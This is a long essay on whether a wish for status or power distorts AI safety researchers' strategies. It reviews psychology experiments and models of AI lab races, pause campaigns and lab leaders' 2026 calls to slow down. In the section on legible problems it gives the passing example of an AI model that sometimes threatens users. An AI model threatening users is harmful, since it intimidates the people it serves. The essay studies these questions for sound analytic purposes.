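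Alpizar and colleagues gave 325 students in Costa Rica similar choices, asking them to pick the society in which an imaginary grandchild would be better off. The average degree of positionality for income was 0.45. Positionality was higher for cars and housing than for holidays and insurance. As in the status survey, many answers were extreme, with 44% of the students below 0.1 and 31% above 1. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some students used a simple rule to save effort, or wanted to see themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status.

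The averages of 0.45 for income and 0.52 for status are close, and the studies used different people and somewhat different questions, so they give little reason to think that people are much more competitive about respect than about pay. The figures also depend on the formula. The Costa Rican average falls to 0.40 if the formula assumes that people compare incomes by subtracting instead of dividing.

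Surveys in Europe found a similar pattern. *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety were not. In Germany, *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) found the most competitive answers for household income and children's IQ. People who generally compared themselves with others more were also more likely to choose being ahead over having more.

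The Swedish result for car safety suggests that people may want AI to be safe without caring whether they are safer than others, even if they compete hard for credit for making it safe.

All these surveys ask about imaginary worlds, and small changes in the question may matter. Only 20% of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents would rather have one week of holiday when others had none than two weeks when others had four. About half of the Costa Rican students made a similar choice. The difference could come from culture or from how the researchers asked the question. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues more broadly that answers depend on the structure of the survey and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income, not relative income.

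The problem is worse for status than for salary, because people know what a salary is but aren't used to thinking of status as a number such as 4.08. On the other hand, people may hide how competitive they are, as Anderson and Hildreth suspect their online respondents did. Someone can also want to be ahead of others without wanting to be far ahead, which the University of Vermont called being "just ahead of the Joneses" in its summary of later research by Solnick.

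None of these samples consisted of AI researchers. People who choose a career in AI safety for altruistic reasons might be less competitive than the average student or online worker, or more competitive if the field attracts people who want to do something historic. We can't infer which is true from the Mechanical Turk estimate of 0.52.

### Believing that somebody has to lose

Researchers measure zero-sum beliefs separately from the wish to outrank others. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026), Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. They asked how much people agreed with four statements that one group's economic gains generally come at another's expense. The statements were about ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade with each other, and income classes.

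People who gave a zero-sum answer to one question tended to give zero-sum answers to the others, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues take this as a sign of a general outlook and combined the answers into a single index of zero-sum thinking. Younger people and people in the poorest households scored higher on average. Democrats scored higher than Republicans overall, but Republicans were more zero-sum about citizenship.

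Family history seems to matter too. People whose families had become better off over generations, or had immigrated to the United States, tended to think in less zero-sum terms. Black respondents with enslaved ancestors were more zero-sum than other Black respondents. Using a separate survey of 72 countries, Chinoy and colleagues found less zero-sum thinking among people who had grown up during faster economic growth. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people learn zero-sum beliefs in circumstances where those beliefs are true, and may keep them or pass them on when circumstances change.

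People can believe that one group gains only at another's expense without wanting to win. Americans with a more zero-sum outlook were more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor and affirmative action for women and African Americans. They may think the rich got rich at the expense of the poor and want to correct that. They also favoured tighter limits on immigration, which looks more like protecting their own side. Similarly, someone who thinks a race to build AGI must have a loser might try to win it or stop it.

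It is hard to guess how AI researchers would score. More educated people were generally less zero-sum. People with postgraduate degrees scored somewhat higher, but that pattern did not hold up well when Chinoy and colleagues looked only at the most attentive respondents. Also, none of the four questions was about status. A researcher could believe that trade makes every country richer and still think that only one person can be the most admired in her field.

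*Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs (2025)*, which reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants, describes a stable tendency to overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs are. Two AI safety groups could both think there was enough credit to share, yet keep their best ideas to themselves because each expected the other to take as much credit as it could.

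## What does the wish for status do to generosity, confidence and moral argument?

People who want respect tend to do whatever earns it in their group. A hunter may share his meat, and a doctoral student may try to sound sure of himself in seminars. So even if nearly everyone wants status, that wish could make altruists' plans better or worse, depending on what the people around them admire. Some of the best evidence that the wish for status can do good comes from experiments in which people give away money.

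### Giving more when others can see

Competitive altruism means trying to be more generous than others because generosity brings status. *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (Hardy and Van Vugt, 2006) tested the idea on 66 students, with an average age of about 17, in groups of three. Each student received 100 pence and chose how much to put into a group fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and split it equally, so a student who put in a penny got two-thirds of a penny back, and so did each of the other two. The students finished with 200 pence each if all three gave everything, compared with 100 each if they all kept their money.

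After the first round, the 11 public groups saw what each member had given and the 11 private groups did not. The students then rated one another on questions such as who would make a good spokesperson, chose a leader and played again. In the public groups, more generous students got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and 82% of the choices for leader went to the person who had given most. In the private groups the figure was 36%, about what chance would produce. The biggest givers earned less, 146 pence against 166 for everyone else. In the second round, students in the public groups gave an average of 68 pence and those in the private groups gave 57.

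The students in the public groups may have given more for reasons other than wanting to be admired, though. They had also learned what the others gave, so some may have been returning a favour. The evidence that generosity brings status is stronger than the evidence that people were generous in order to gain it.

In a second experiment, with 50 groups, students could take money from a shared pot. Those who took least got the highest status ratings. The others also preferred them as partners for a later game, rating them 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for those who took most. Anyone who hopes to win money has a selfish reason to want a generous partner, which fits the idea of status as a kind of trade. The published version, *Nice Guys Finish First*, includes an experiment in which generosity brought more status when it cost more.

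In *A Status Theory of Collective Action* (2009), the sociologist Robb Willer also found that people who contributed more to a group effort gained status and influence, and received more valuable gifts. In the last of his four studies, people who had received status for contributing went on to contribute more and thought better of the group. He describes a "virtuous cycle" in which prestige increases a person's actual motivation to help. If he is right, a researcher who starts working on AI safety partly for praise could come to care about it more because she was praised. But she might instead work harder just to get more praise, and we couldn't tell which from her contributions alone.

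People are generally somewhat more generous when they are being watched. *Factors impacting effective altruism* cites a meta-analysis that found a small positive effect and one study in which public donations were 25% larger than private ones. *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me* (Grossman and Levy, 2024) reports an online experiment with 960 people in which those who felt watched gave more money on average but were no more likely to give.

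These extra gifts do good. In Hardy and Van Vugt's game, every extra penny in the fund made the group as a whole a penny richer, whatever the giver wanted in return.

Generosity doesn't always raise a person's rank, however. In research by Nir Halevy, Robert Livingston and others, groups facing a mock competition with a rival group were more likely to elect a dominant representative than a prestigious one (Stanford GSB, 2011). Livingston explains in Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last* that generous people win admiration but look less tough. So people who want to lead a movement that sees itself as fighting an enemy may have less reason to be generous.

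The best-known experiments on status and doing good are about shopping. In *Going Green to Be Seen*, Griskevicius, Tybur and Van den Bergh (2010) had some of their 168 students read a story about starting a job at an impressive company and hoping for promotion. The rest read about a lost concert ticket or read nothing. All then chose between luxurious products and less luxurious but greener ones at the same price. The job story raised the share choosing the green car from 37% to 55%, and the green household cleaner from 26% to 42%. The rise for a dishwasher, from 34% to 49%, fell just short of statistical significance.

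In another experiment, with 93 students, the status story made green products more attractive when students imagined shopping in a store, but not when they imagined shopping alone online. In a third, with 156 students, the story had this effect when the green product cost about a fifth more than the ordinary one, but not when it cost less. Griskevicius and his colleagues reasoned that buying an expensive green product shows that you are caring and rich, while buying a cheap one may suggest that you couldn't afford anything better.

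Lazarevic, Wagge and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative registered replication of Griskevicius et al. (2010)*, repeated the first of these experiments with 3,774 people in six countries, more than twenty times the original sample, and found no effect. They point out that the story may not have made people want status this time. Most sites didn't check, and the one that did found that the story raised the wish for status by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 3.69 in the original research. The theory could therefore still be true. But the experiments on privacy and price used the same story and had even smaller samples than the original version of the first experiment, so they are weak evidence too. Studies like Hardy and Van Vugt's and Willer's are better evidence for competitive altruism, because people in them gave up something real and others could reward them for it.

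### Admiring the sacrifice and overlooking the result

If people most admired those who did the most good, a wish for admiration would be nearly harmless. Johnson (2019), in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, tested whether they do by having 598 Americans read about charitable donors. Depending on the version, one donor, Julia, gave $20, $200 or $2,000, and her money cured the blindness of either one Ethiopian child or ten. Each participant read one version and rated from 0 to 10 how praiseworthy the gift was.

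A gift ten times as large earned about 0.4 points more praise. Helping ten times as many people earned about 0.16 points more, which Johnson could not distinguish from no effect. He concludes that people praise donors for what they sacrifice and largely ignore how much good they do.

That conclusion may be too strong. The margins of error are wide enough that both could matter equally. Participants also had nothing to compare the result with. Most people have a good idea of how much $2,000 is, but few know whether $200 is a lot to pay to cure one child.

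In a second study, Johnson told about 600 other people that the donor already gave 30% of a modest salary to charity. The size of the gift now mattered less, at 0.25 points for a tenfold increase, and the number of people helped mattered about as much, at 0.28. Johnson had not predicted that the number helped would matter, and he advises caution until someone repeats the result. The result would make sense, though, because observers who already know that someone is generous don't need another sacrifice as proof. If that explanation is right, a newcomer to a field may have to demonstrate dedication, while a person with an established reputation can get credit for results.

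Burum, Nowak and Hoffman, in *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism* (2020), argue that results bring donors little credit because people tend to reward behaviour that is well defined and easy to see. Everyone at a fundraising dinner can see who raised a hand, but few could say what each charity will achieve with the money. A donor who gets the same applause for supporting any charity gains nothing socially by looking for a better one. Over generations, through genes or culture, people have come to want to give without caring much whether their giving is effective.

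In five experiments, they found that donors paid more attention to effectiveness when they were helping themselves or their families, so ordinary donors are able to consider it. People who rewarded others for giving took account of neither effectiveness nor the amount given. The finding about the amount is hard to reconcile with Johnson's results. The difference between helping family and helping strangers could also have another explanation, since people care more about their relatives and would try harder to help them well even if nobody praised them for it.

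A wish for status may not be needed to explain ineffective giving. In *Effective altruism and the human mind*, Schubert and Caviola describe a study in which most people preferred to fund cancer research even after reading that experts rated arthritis research as more effective. People feel strongly about cancer, and others rarely criticise a donor for following her feelings. Schubert and Caviola think observers usually fail to encourage effective giving rather than punish it. Many wouldn't recognise it anyway. When Schubert, Caviola and a colleague asked 170 people to name a highly effective charity, only five named one that experts had identified.

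People may also admire a kind of help that they know is less useful. *Moral signaling through donations of money and time* reports that people judge giving time to be more virtuous than giving money, although they correctly believe that money helps more people. They see those who give time as more emotionally invested. The difference shrank and even reversed when the same donation of money was described as a week's salary, which makes the sacrifice easier to imagine.

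The visible sign of a good deed sometimes does a little harm. *The Paradox of 'Green to be Seen'* observed shoppers at a high-status sustainable grocery chain and at a lower-status chain. Shoppers at the sustainable chain were more likely to carry the shop's branded bags, but also more likely to buy a new bag instead of bringing their own.

Yudkin, Prosser and Crockett suggest in *Actions Speak Louder Than Outcomes in Judgments of Prosocial Behavior* that observers' praise depends both on how much a deed helps and on how it feels to perform. So a wish for praise probably pushes people towards doing good, but gives them only a weak reason to find out which good deeds work best.

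### Seeming sure, and becoming sure

Observers often find it hard to judge a person's skill or results, and may judge skill by confidence instead. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, gave about 240 business students a list of historical names, events and books and asked which ones they recognised. Some, such as "Queen Shaddock", were made up. The students who claimed to recognise the most made-up items tended to have the highest status in their project teams at the end of the term.

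In other experiments, Anderson and his co-authors found that overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent. They also found that a stronger wish for status made people more overconfident. The second finding is some of the most direct support for Dai's mechanism, because it means wanting to be admired can change what people believe about themselves as well as what they say.

Overconfident people may not lose much status when their overconfidence is exposed. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) reports three studies in which group members still thought well of such people after learning how they had really performed.

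Overconfidence can also spread. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, asked 104 students to guess strangers' personalities from photographs and then to estimate how they ranked at the task among students at their university. On average, the students got 17 of 100 ratings right, and their estimates of their rank were unrelated to their actual rank.

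The experimenters then paired the students at random to work on new photographs for 15 minutes. Afterwards, each student again estimated how well their original guesses, made alone, had ranked. Partners' overconfidence was uncorrelated before they worked together, but afterwards the correlation was 0.32. For every extra ten percentile points by which a partner had initially overrated themselves, a student's final self-rating was about 1.5 points higher, after allowing for the student's own initial overconfidence.

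Cheng and her colleagues ran further experiments that controlled what participants learned about each other, because two people who chat pleasantly for 15 minutes might both cheer up and rate themselves more highly. In one experiment with 425 people, participants saw how a partner had ranked himself or herself and the partner's real rank, and had an incentive to judge themselves accurately. Those who saw overconfident partners still became more overconfident. Across the later experiments, overconfidence spread from one person to a second and then to a third, lasted for days, and carried over to unrelated tasks. People picked it up only from members of their own group, and didn't report noticing any influence.

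A community could therefore become overconfident even if only a few members exaggerated their confidence to gain status. The others would sincerely adopt some of that overconfidence, and an outsider's doubts might do little to correct it, since people don't seem to copy the confidence of outsiders.

These experiments concern overconfidence about how you rank against others. The researcher with the ambitious alignment plan makes a different mistake when she underestimates the chance of disaster. Someone who overrates her ability may well overrate her plan, but Cheng and her colleagues didn't test that.

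### Taking risks in front of equals

A wish for status might also make people accept risks that they estimate correctly. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2008), in *Relative status regulates risky decision making about resources in men*, asked people to choose between recovering a smaller part of a loss for certain and gambling on recovering more, with both options worth the same on average. For example, someone might choose between getting back $200 for sure and a one-in-three chance of getting back $600. Ermer and her colleagues varied whether participants believed the people watching and evaluating them had lower, equal or higher status.

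In two experiments by Ermer and her colleagues, men were more likely to gamble when they thought people of equal status were watching. Observers of lower or higher status didn't have this effect, and no observers had it on women. The effect was also absent when the decision was about medical treatment instead of money. The researchers had predicted this pattern from theories of dominance, according to which men compete hardest with rivals close to their own rank because the order between them isn't settled.

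The pattern is quite specific, which supports a theory that predicted it but limits what we can infer about other risks. The gamble was worth as much on average as the sure thing, so the men who gambled could look bold without giving up any expected value. This doesn't show whether they would have taken a bad bet, or one whose losses fell on other people.

### Moral argument as a way to be admired

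The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call moral talk that people use to seek status "moral grandstanding". They think it encourages people to outdo one another. If one person says that a company should apologise for polluting a river, the next may demand a fine and a third may call for prison sentences, each trying to seem more morally serious than the last. None of them need be lying, and the third might be right. But a group that argues like this can end up with a more extreme position than its members would have reached by thinking about the case alone.

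Grubbs, Warmke, Tosi and colleagues (2019), in *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, built a questionnaire to measure this motive. Its two parts correspond roughly to prestige and dominance. People score high on the first if they say they share their moral and political beliefs to inspire others, and high on the second if they say they do it to make people who disagree feel bad or ashamed. The team ran six studies, including surveys of 1,063, 2,000 and 2,519 Americans chosen to resemble the US population. People who scored higher had more status-seeking personalities and reported more moral and political conflict in their daily lives.

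The link with conflict is only a correlation. People who quarrel a lot may learn to argue to win, and some people may be combative in everything they do. Two of the six studies questioned people a second time, but only a week or a month later, which is little time for a personality trait to change anyone's relationships.

The questionnaire also doesn't reliably separate grandstanders from sincere campaigners. A woman who wants to end factory farming will hope that her views inspire others, whether or not she cares about being admired, and she may argue with her family about them. The questions about shaming opponents measure worse behavior, but people can also shame others out of anger, with no thought of their own rank. And someone who grandstands without knowing it, as Dai's theory would lead us to expect, could answer honestly and still get a low score. The research makes it plausible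 that status-seeking causes some moral conflict, but it doesn't show how much, or whether status-seeking makes people's moral conclusions worse.

### Would researchers behave like the people in these experiments?

A researcher who proposes a plan for making AI safe has a stronger reason to seek her colleagues' respect than a student with 100 pence in a one-hour experiment has to seek the respect of the other participants. She will meet the same colleagues for years, and their opinion affects whether she gets a job. They also have more time to find out whether she deserves their respect.

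Her audience may also care more about results than a donor's friends do. Schubert and Caviola describe an experiment in which most people thought an ordinary donor should support cancer research, the more emotionally appealing choice, but that the president of a medical research centre should prioritise the more effective arthritis research. People expect someone who decides on behalf of others to choose the more effective option. A researcher with influence over AI policy is more like the president than the donor, so the findings about ineffective giving shouldn't be applied to her too directly.

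But participants in that experiment were told which research independent evaluators considered more effective. Colleagues who want to reward the most effective plan for the next century have no such evaluations. They can see how hard someone works, how much salary she gave up and how confidently she speaks. If Burum and his colleagues are right that people reward what is easy to see, specialists who sincerely value effectiveness might still reward dedication and confidence.

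The findings on overconfidence probably apply to AI safety researchers better than the other findings do. The students who guessed personalities had no idea how well they were doing, and they worked with people from their own university. AI safety researchers also get little feedback about whether a long-term plan will work, and many talk mostly to one another. Some have practised making forecasts and checking the results, which may protect them from overconfidence, but practice on questions that resolve within a year may not help much with a plan that nobody can test for decades.

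The experiments on risk apply least well here, because they found an effect only in men and only when the men were trying to recover money. A man who gambles in front of his peers to win back $600 may still be very careful about a decision that could kill people.

Nobody in any of these studies had to choose between a plan that would bring them more admiration and one that would do strangers more good, so we can't infer from them how much weight a typical researcher puts on credit. A closer test would be to ask specialists how likely a plan is to end in disaster, and compare the answers of people whose names are on it with those of equally expert people who will get no credit if it goes ahead. Even then, the people who wrote the plan might be more optimistic because they understood it better, or because only optimists would have bothered to write it.

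## Which AI safety strategies would a wish for status or power favour?

The experiments on generosity, confidence and risk didn't ask anyone to choose a strategy for AI safety. But we can test Dai's idea on real strategies by asking which ones people would favour if they wanted credit or control as well as a safe outcome, and then looking at what people actually do.

A wish for status would favour different strategies depending on whose admiration a person wants. An engineer at an AI company and a speaker at a protest outside its offices could want status equally. A wish for status can explain any choice if we pick the audience after seeing the choice, so a fair test has to name the audience first. For most people who work on AI safety, a reasonable guess is that the audience is other people who work on AI and the foundations that fund research.

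### Building safe AGI first

Whoever builds the first safe AGI may get more credit than any inventor in history, and perhaps a great deal of control over what happens next. People who want status or power are therefore likely to favour trying to build it first, especially if they think they can succeed.

Altruists can also have good reasons to want to build AGI first. If somebody will build it soon anyway, it is better that careful people get there before others. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build it. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to copy, and its rivals may have to match its good practices to attract staff. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Both an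 altruist who agreed with him and someone who wanted status would try to stay near the front.

An invented race between two labs shows how much a wish to be first can matter. Each lab values a safe outcome at 100, whoever brings it about, and being first at a further S. A disaster is worth nothing to either. The chance of disaster is 10% if both labs are careful, 20% if one is fast and 40% if both are. A lab that is fast alone always comes first, and otherwise each has an even chance. A lab's expected payoff is the chance of a safe outcome times what that outcome is worth to it on average:

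| | Other lab careful | Other lab fast |
|---|---|---|
| This lab careful | 0.9 × (100 + S/2) = 90 + 0.45S | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |
| This lab fast | 0.8 × (100 + S) = 80 + 0.8S | 0.6 × (100 + S/2) = 60 + 0.3S |

If S is 0, a lab does better by being careful whatever the other lab does. Once S passes about 29, a lab does better by going fast if its rival is careful, but still does better by being careful if its rival is fast. Above about 67, going fast is better in either case. At S = 100, both labs race and get 90 each, although they would get 135 each if both were careful. Racing also raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 40%.

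At S = 70, a lab races even though it values a safe outcome considerably more than being first.

Wishful thinking about the risk makes racing even more tempting. Suppose the true chance of disaster when one lab goes fast is 30%. A lab that knew this would go fast against a careful rival only if it valued being first at more than 80. If it had persuaded itself that the chance was 20%, it would go fast if it valued being first at more than 29.

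But S could also stand for profit, and even a lab with S = 0 might race if it distrusted its rival. Suppose a lab cares only about the world and values a safe future at 100 if it builds the AI itself. It will go fast against a careful rival if it values a safe future in the rival's hands at less than about 78, and will go fast whatever the rival does if that value is below 60. An onlooker couldn't distinguish this behaviour from a glory-seeking lab's. Distrust and the wish for status can also mix, since people who badly want to win have a reason to think poorly of their competitors.

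To tell an altruistic lab from one that wants to be first, we would have to see what the lab does when a rival that it admits is equally careful takes the lead. An altruistic lab should be willing to hold back, share its safety research or merge, while one that wants to be first will probably find new reasons to doubt the rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar race in which each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the "enmity" between teams. In the two-lab race, e would be S ÷ (100 + S), or 0.5 when S is 100.

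If there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, this raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also costs it ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now runs a greater risk. The gain and the cost balance when

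s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams raise it to 80%. If two teams halve their enmity to 0.25, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more. If each team in this example knows both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because close rivals cut corners to get ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result by showing that teams may also learn that they are far apart, and then they compete less.

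If enmity between firms is the problem, sharing the prize should help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends a model of AI competition by having every firm promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, so firms can take more care over safety. But this assumes that the winner can divide the prize. A company can't share the fame of having built the first safe AGI as it can share its profits, and the donation would probably make it more famous.

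People who favour racing often describe the contest with China or other rivals as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing although both would be better off if neither did. *Against Racing to AGI* disputes these payoffs, partly because winning may be worth less than supporters of racing think. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a large advantage for the winner makes waiting so unattractive that players race however big the catastrophe would be.

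### The plan the field began with

Dai thinks AI safety started with the wrong plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most influential early writers, wanted to build a "Friendly AI" that would share human values before anybody built an unfriendly one. Dai says he argued from the beginning against making this the main plan, though perhaps not hard enough, since he too benefited from the field's early priorities. He thinks the plan still does damage, although Yudkowsky is now trying hard to change it.

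The plan suited people playing the world-saving game that Dai has described. It also seems to have helped inspire some of the companies now racing. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the fear of a machine takeover to a wide public and, according to Transformer, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Ngo counts three leading AGI labs that AI safety advocates helped found. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect something was going wrong. These facts don't show whether the founders wanted glory, and the founders' own words are better evidence on that question.

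One AI safety researcher replied to Dai that we do need to build a friendly AI before an unfriendly one, and that people can work on this while others try to ban the dangerous kind. The researcher used "racing" to mean working as fast as possible, not beating anyone, and argued that even the best laws would only delay unfriendly AI, so a lasting solution has to come from technical research. Another participant answered that friendly AI may have to come first, but the plan to build it need not get the most money and effort.

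The defence of parallel efforts works better for alignment research than for founding a lab. A method that any company can use protects everyone, and its inventors don't need to control the company that uses it. Someone who also insists on building the AGI needs a further argument, for example that nobody else would use the method properly.

### Jobs at AI companies and problems that few people can see

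A safety researcher at a leading AI company gets a good salary, access to the newest models and some of the company's prestige. She may also do a lot of good. Some people in the field argue that safety-minded staff push companies towards safer choices, and much alignment research is easier with access to the best models.

Suppose a safety researcher has two job offers. An admired company already has a hundred people working on safety, and a careless one has three. If she wants her peers' respect, she should choose the admired company, even if she would make more difference at the careless one. But the admired company's managers may be more likely to act on what she finds, so an altruist could choose it too. We would learn more about her motives from whether she publishes results that embarrass her employer, or leaves when it breaks a condition she set in advance.

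Her choice of problem may matter more than her choice of employer. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily see or understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI while such a problem looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may release the AI without noticing them.

Dai concludes that solving the most legible problems may do little good, or even do harm, because it makes AGI arrive sooner. For example, a company might delay releasing a model because it sometimes threatens users. If a researcher fixes this behaviour, the company releases the model sooner, while it still has a subtler fault that nobody has noticed. A commenter on Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* adds that alignment work at AI labs will almost by definition concern legible problems.

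Other readers doubted that leaders are so cautious. One thought competition would push companies to release a system even if everyone could see a 20% chance of catastrophe, which would make fixing the visible problems very valuable. Another pointed out that problems can be partly legible, and that working on one may help other people see it.

People who want status have reason to avoid illegible problems, because nobody will admire a solution to a problem they can't see. The altruistic reason to work on these problems is that they are the most likely to be overlooked. Dai's list of illegible problems includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

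Dai's argument implies an unusually good test of whether someone is motivated by altruism or by credit. He advises people to stop working directly on a problem once leaders understand it, if other problems are still hidden. An altruist who accepted his argument would then leave, but someone who wanted credit would be strongly tempted to stay, because the work would just be starting to bring them recognition. The test doesn't work on people who think Dai is wrong, since they have an honest reason to stay.

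Dai has a related worry about newer research areas, such as the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of power and AI-driven manipulation. He thinks some of these problems may take decades to solve and therefore require a very long pause. If a movement to solve them doesn't say so early on, its members' jobs, identities and status will come to depend on having promising solutions, and they will find it harder to admit that the world should stop and wait.

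His critics replied that no pause anyone could achieve would be long enough, whatever researchers had at stake, and that people have already worked on some of these problems for centuries. If the first reply is true, a pause is a poor plan, but the researchers' optimism is no more reliable. One could ask people in these areas how likely they are to succeed within ten years, and put the same question to equally expert people who work on something else.

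### Campaigning for a pause

If people in AI safety mostly want the respect of others in AI, they will probably undervalue a pause, because even a successful campaign for one would bring them little recognition. No AGI would appear, nobody could prove that it would have been dangerous, and thousands of activists and officials would share the credit. An altruist may still want a pause, because it would give researchers time to solve alignment and the public time to decide what it wants.

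For years, many people working on AI safety seemed to undervalue slowing AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes how people around her spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI and found it very hard, but dismissed slowing AI down as wildly ambitious because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace objects that they held the two plans to different standards. She points out that societies often hold back valuable technology out of caution. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

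The double standard fits a wish for status quite well, since designing a perfect AI is a much grander achievement than lobbying for delay. But there were other reasons to dislike delay. Some people feared that less careful countries would overtake the United States, and mathematicians may simply prefer working on mathematics to working on politics. Grace also noticed selfish or silly motives that had little to do with status. People hoped that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, found it fascinating to work out how minds operate, or felt uncomfortable opposing other people's projects.

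By 2026, campaigning for a pause could bring a lot of attention. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had toured to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Transformer reports that he spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March, and that both men had met Senator Bernie Sanders the month before. A fellowship was helping content creators cover AI safety on TikTok and YouTube. The protest drew at most a couple of hundred people, but its speakers could reach a much larger audience online.

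Yudkowsky and Soares had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. If they had cared only about the reputation of their old plan, they would probably have stuck to it. But their new plan brought them a bigger audience, so the change is weak evidence about their motives. Better evidence would be people who called for a pause when their colleagues still treated the subject as close to taboo. They risked losing the respect of those colleagues, the audience we would have expected them to care about most.

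### Influence over governments, and the backlash

Advisers who draft a clause in an AI law may have a lot of power but hardly any fame, so shaping AI law should appeal more to people who want control than to people who want admiration. It also has a strong altruistic justification, since only governments can bind every company in a country or negotiate treaties. If these advisers also support rules that limit their own influence, such as giving decisions to an elected body that may disagree with them, that is some evidence that they aren't mainly seeking power.

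In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo argues that the world has strong defences against anyone who seems to be seeking power, whatever their reasons. In his examples from AI safety, critics attacked companies for keeping their models private and objected to the field's dependence on billionaires, journalists hinted at conspiracies, and AI ethicists asked whose values the machines would have. A movement to speed up open-source AI also grew in opposition.

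Ngo thinks this suspicion is useful, because people often invent good arguments after they have decided to take power. He also expects the struggle to become harder for AI safety advocates, because the people who are best at winning power will join in as more people realise that control over AI matters. He advises informing the public, designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power, and caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI risk and more about whether they are competent.

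A later reviewer gave Ngo's post a score of zero, accepting most of its facts but thinking Ngo had badly underrated political polarisation. The reviewer expects that once American voters care about AI, the parties will take opposite sides even if safety advocates behave modestly. Advocates would then have to choose between staying obscure, which makes laws hard to pass, and becoming prominent, which makes them partisan.

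Events by the spring of 2026 partly supported both men. Venture capitalists and AI executives back Leading the Future, a network of political funds that had reported raising more than $75 million to support the industry. Its donors have money at stake and would probably fight regulation even if humble people proposed it. But a former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as close to the left, while the left in Washington thinks they are the devil. Distrust from both sides fits Ngo's account better than ordinary party conflict would.

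Some safety advocates also resist building a mass movement. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a movement taking on everybody's complaints would stop campaigning about the risk of extinction and damage the field's reputation for expertise. He may be right, but his view would also suit experts who want to keep control, since a broad movement would have leaders and demands they didn't choose.

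### When the leaders of AI companies asked to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits across democracies on the speed of AI progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

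We might have expected these leaders to object if they had wanted above all to be first, but firms that care only about profit can also want to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms, which can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low, and may either race or keep to a safe pace when it is moderate. Once the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and they can keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them. Selfish executives who became more frightened of a disaster could therefore have said much the same as altruistic ones.

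The same goes for offers to stop if everyone else does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei said he would prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that a selfish firm would want this too when the risk is high. But if neither firm is confident enough that the other is rational, both race until disaster. They also find that a firm has little reason to stop if its rival will take a long time to notice. So information can help these firms, because they use it to respond to each other's restraint, although it usually made things worse for Armstrong's teams.

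Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would help it keep that lead. Altman and Musk's support doesn't remove the suspicion of self-interest, because companies that trail have good reason to welcome the leader's offer to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader waits while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up.

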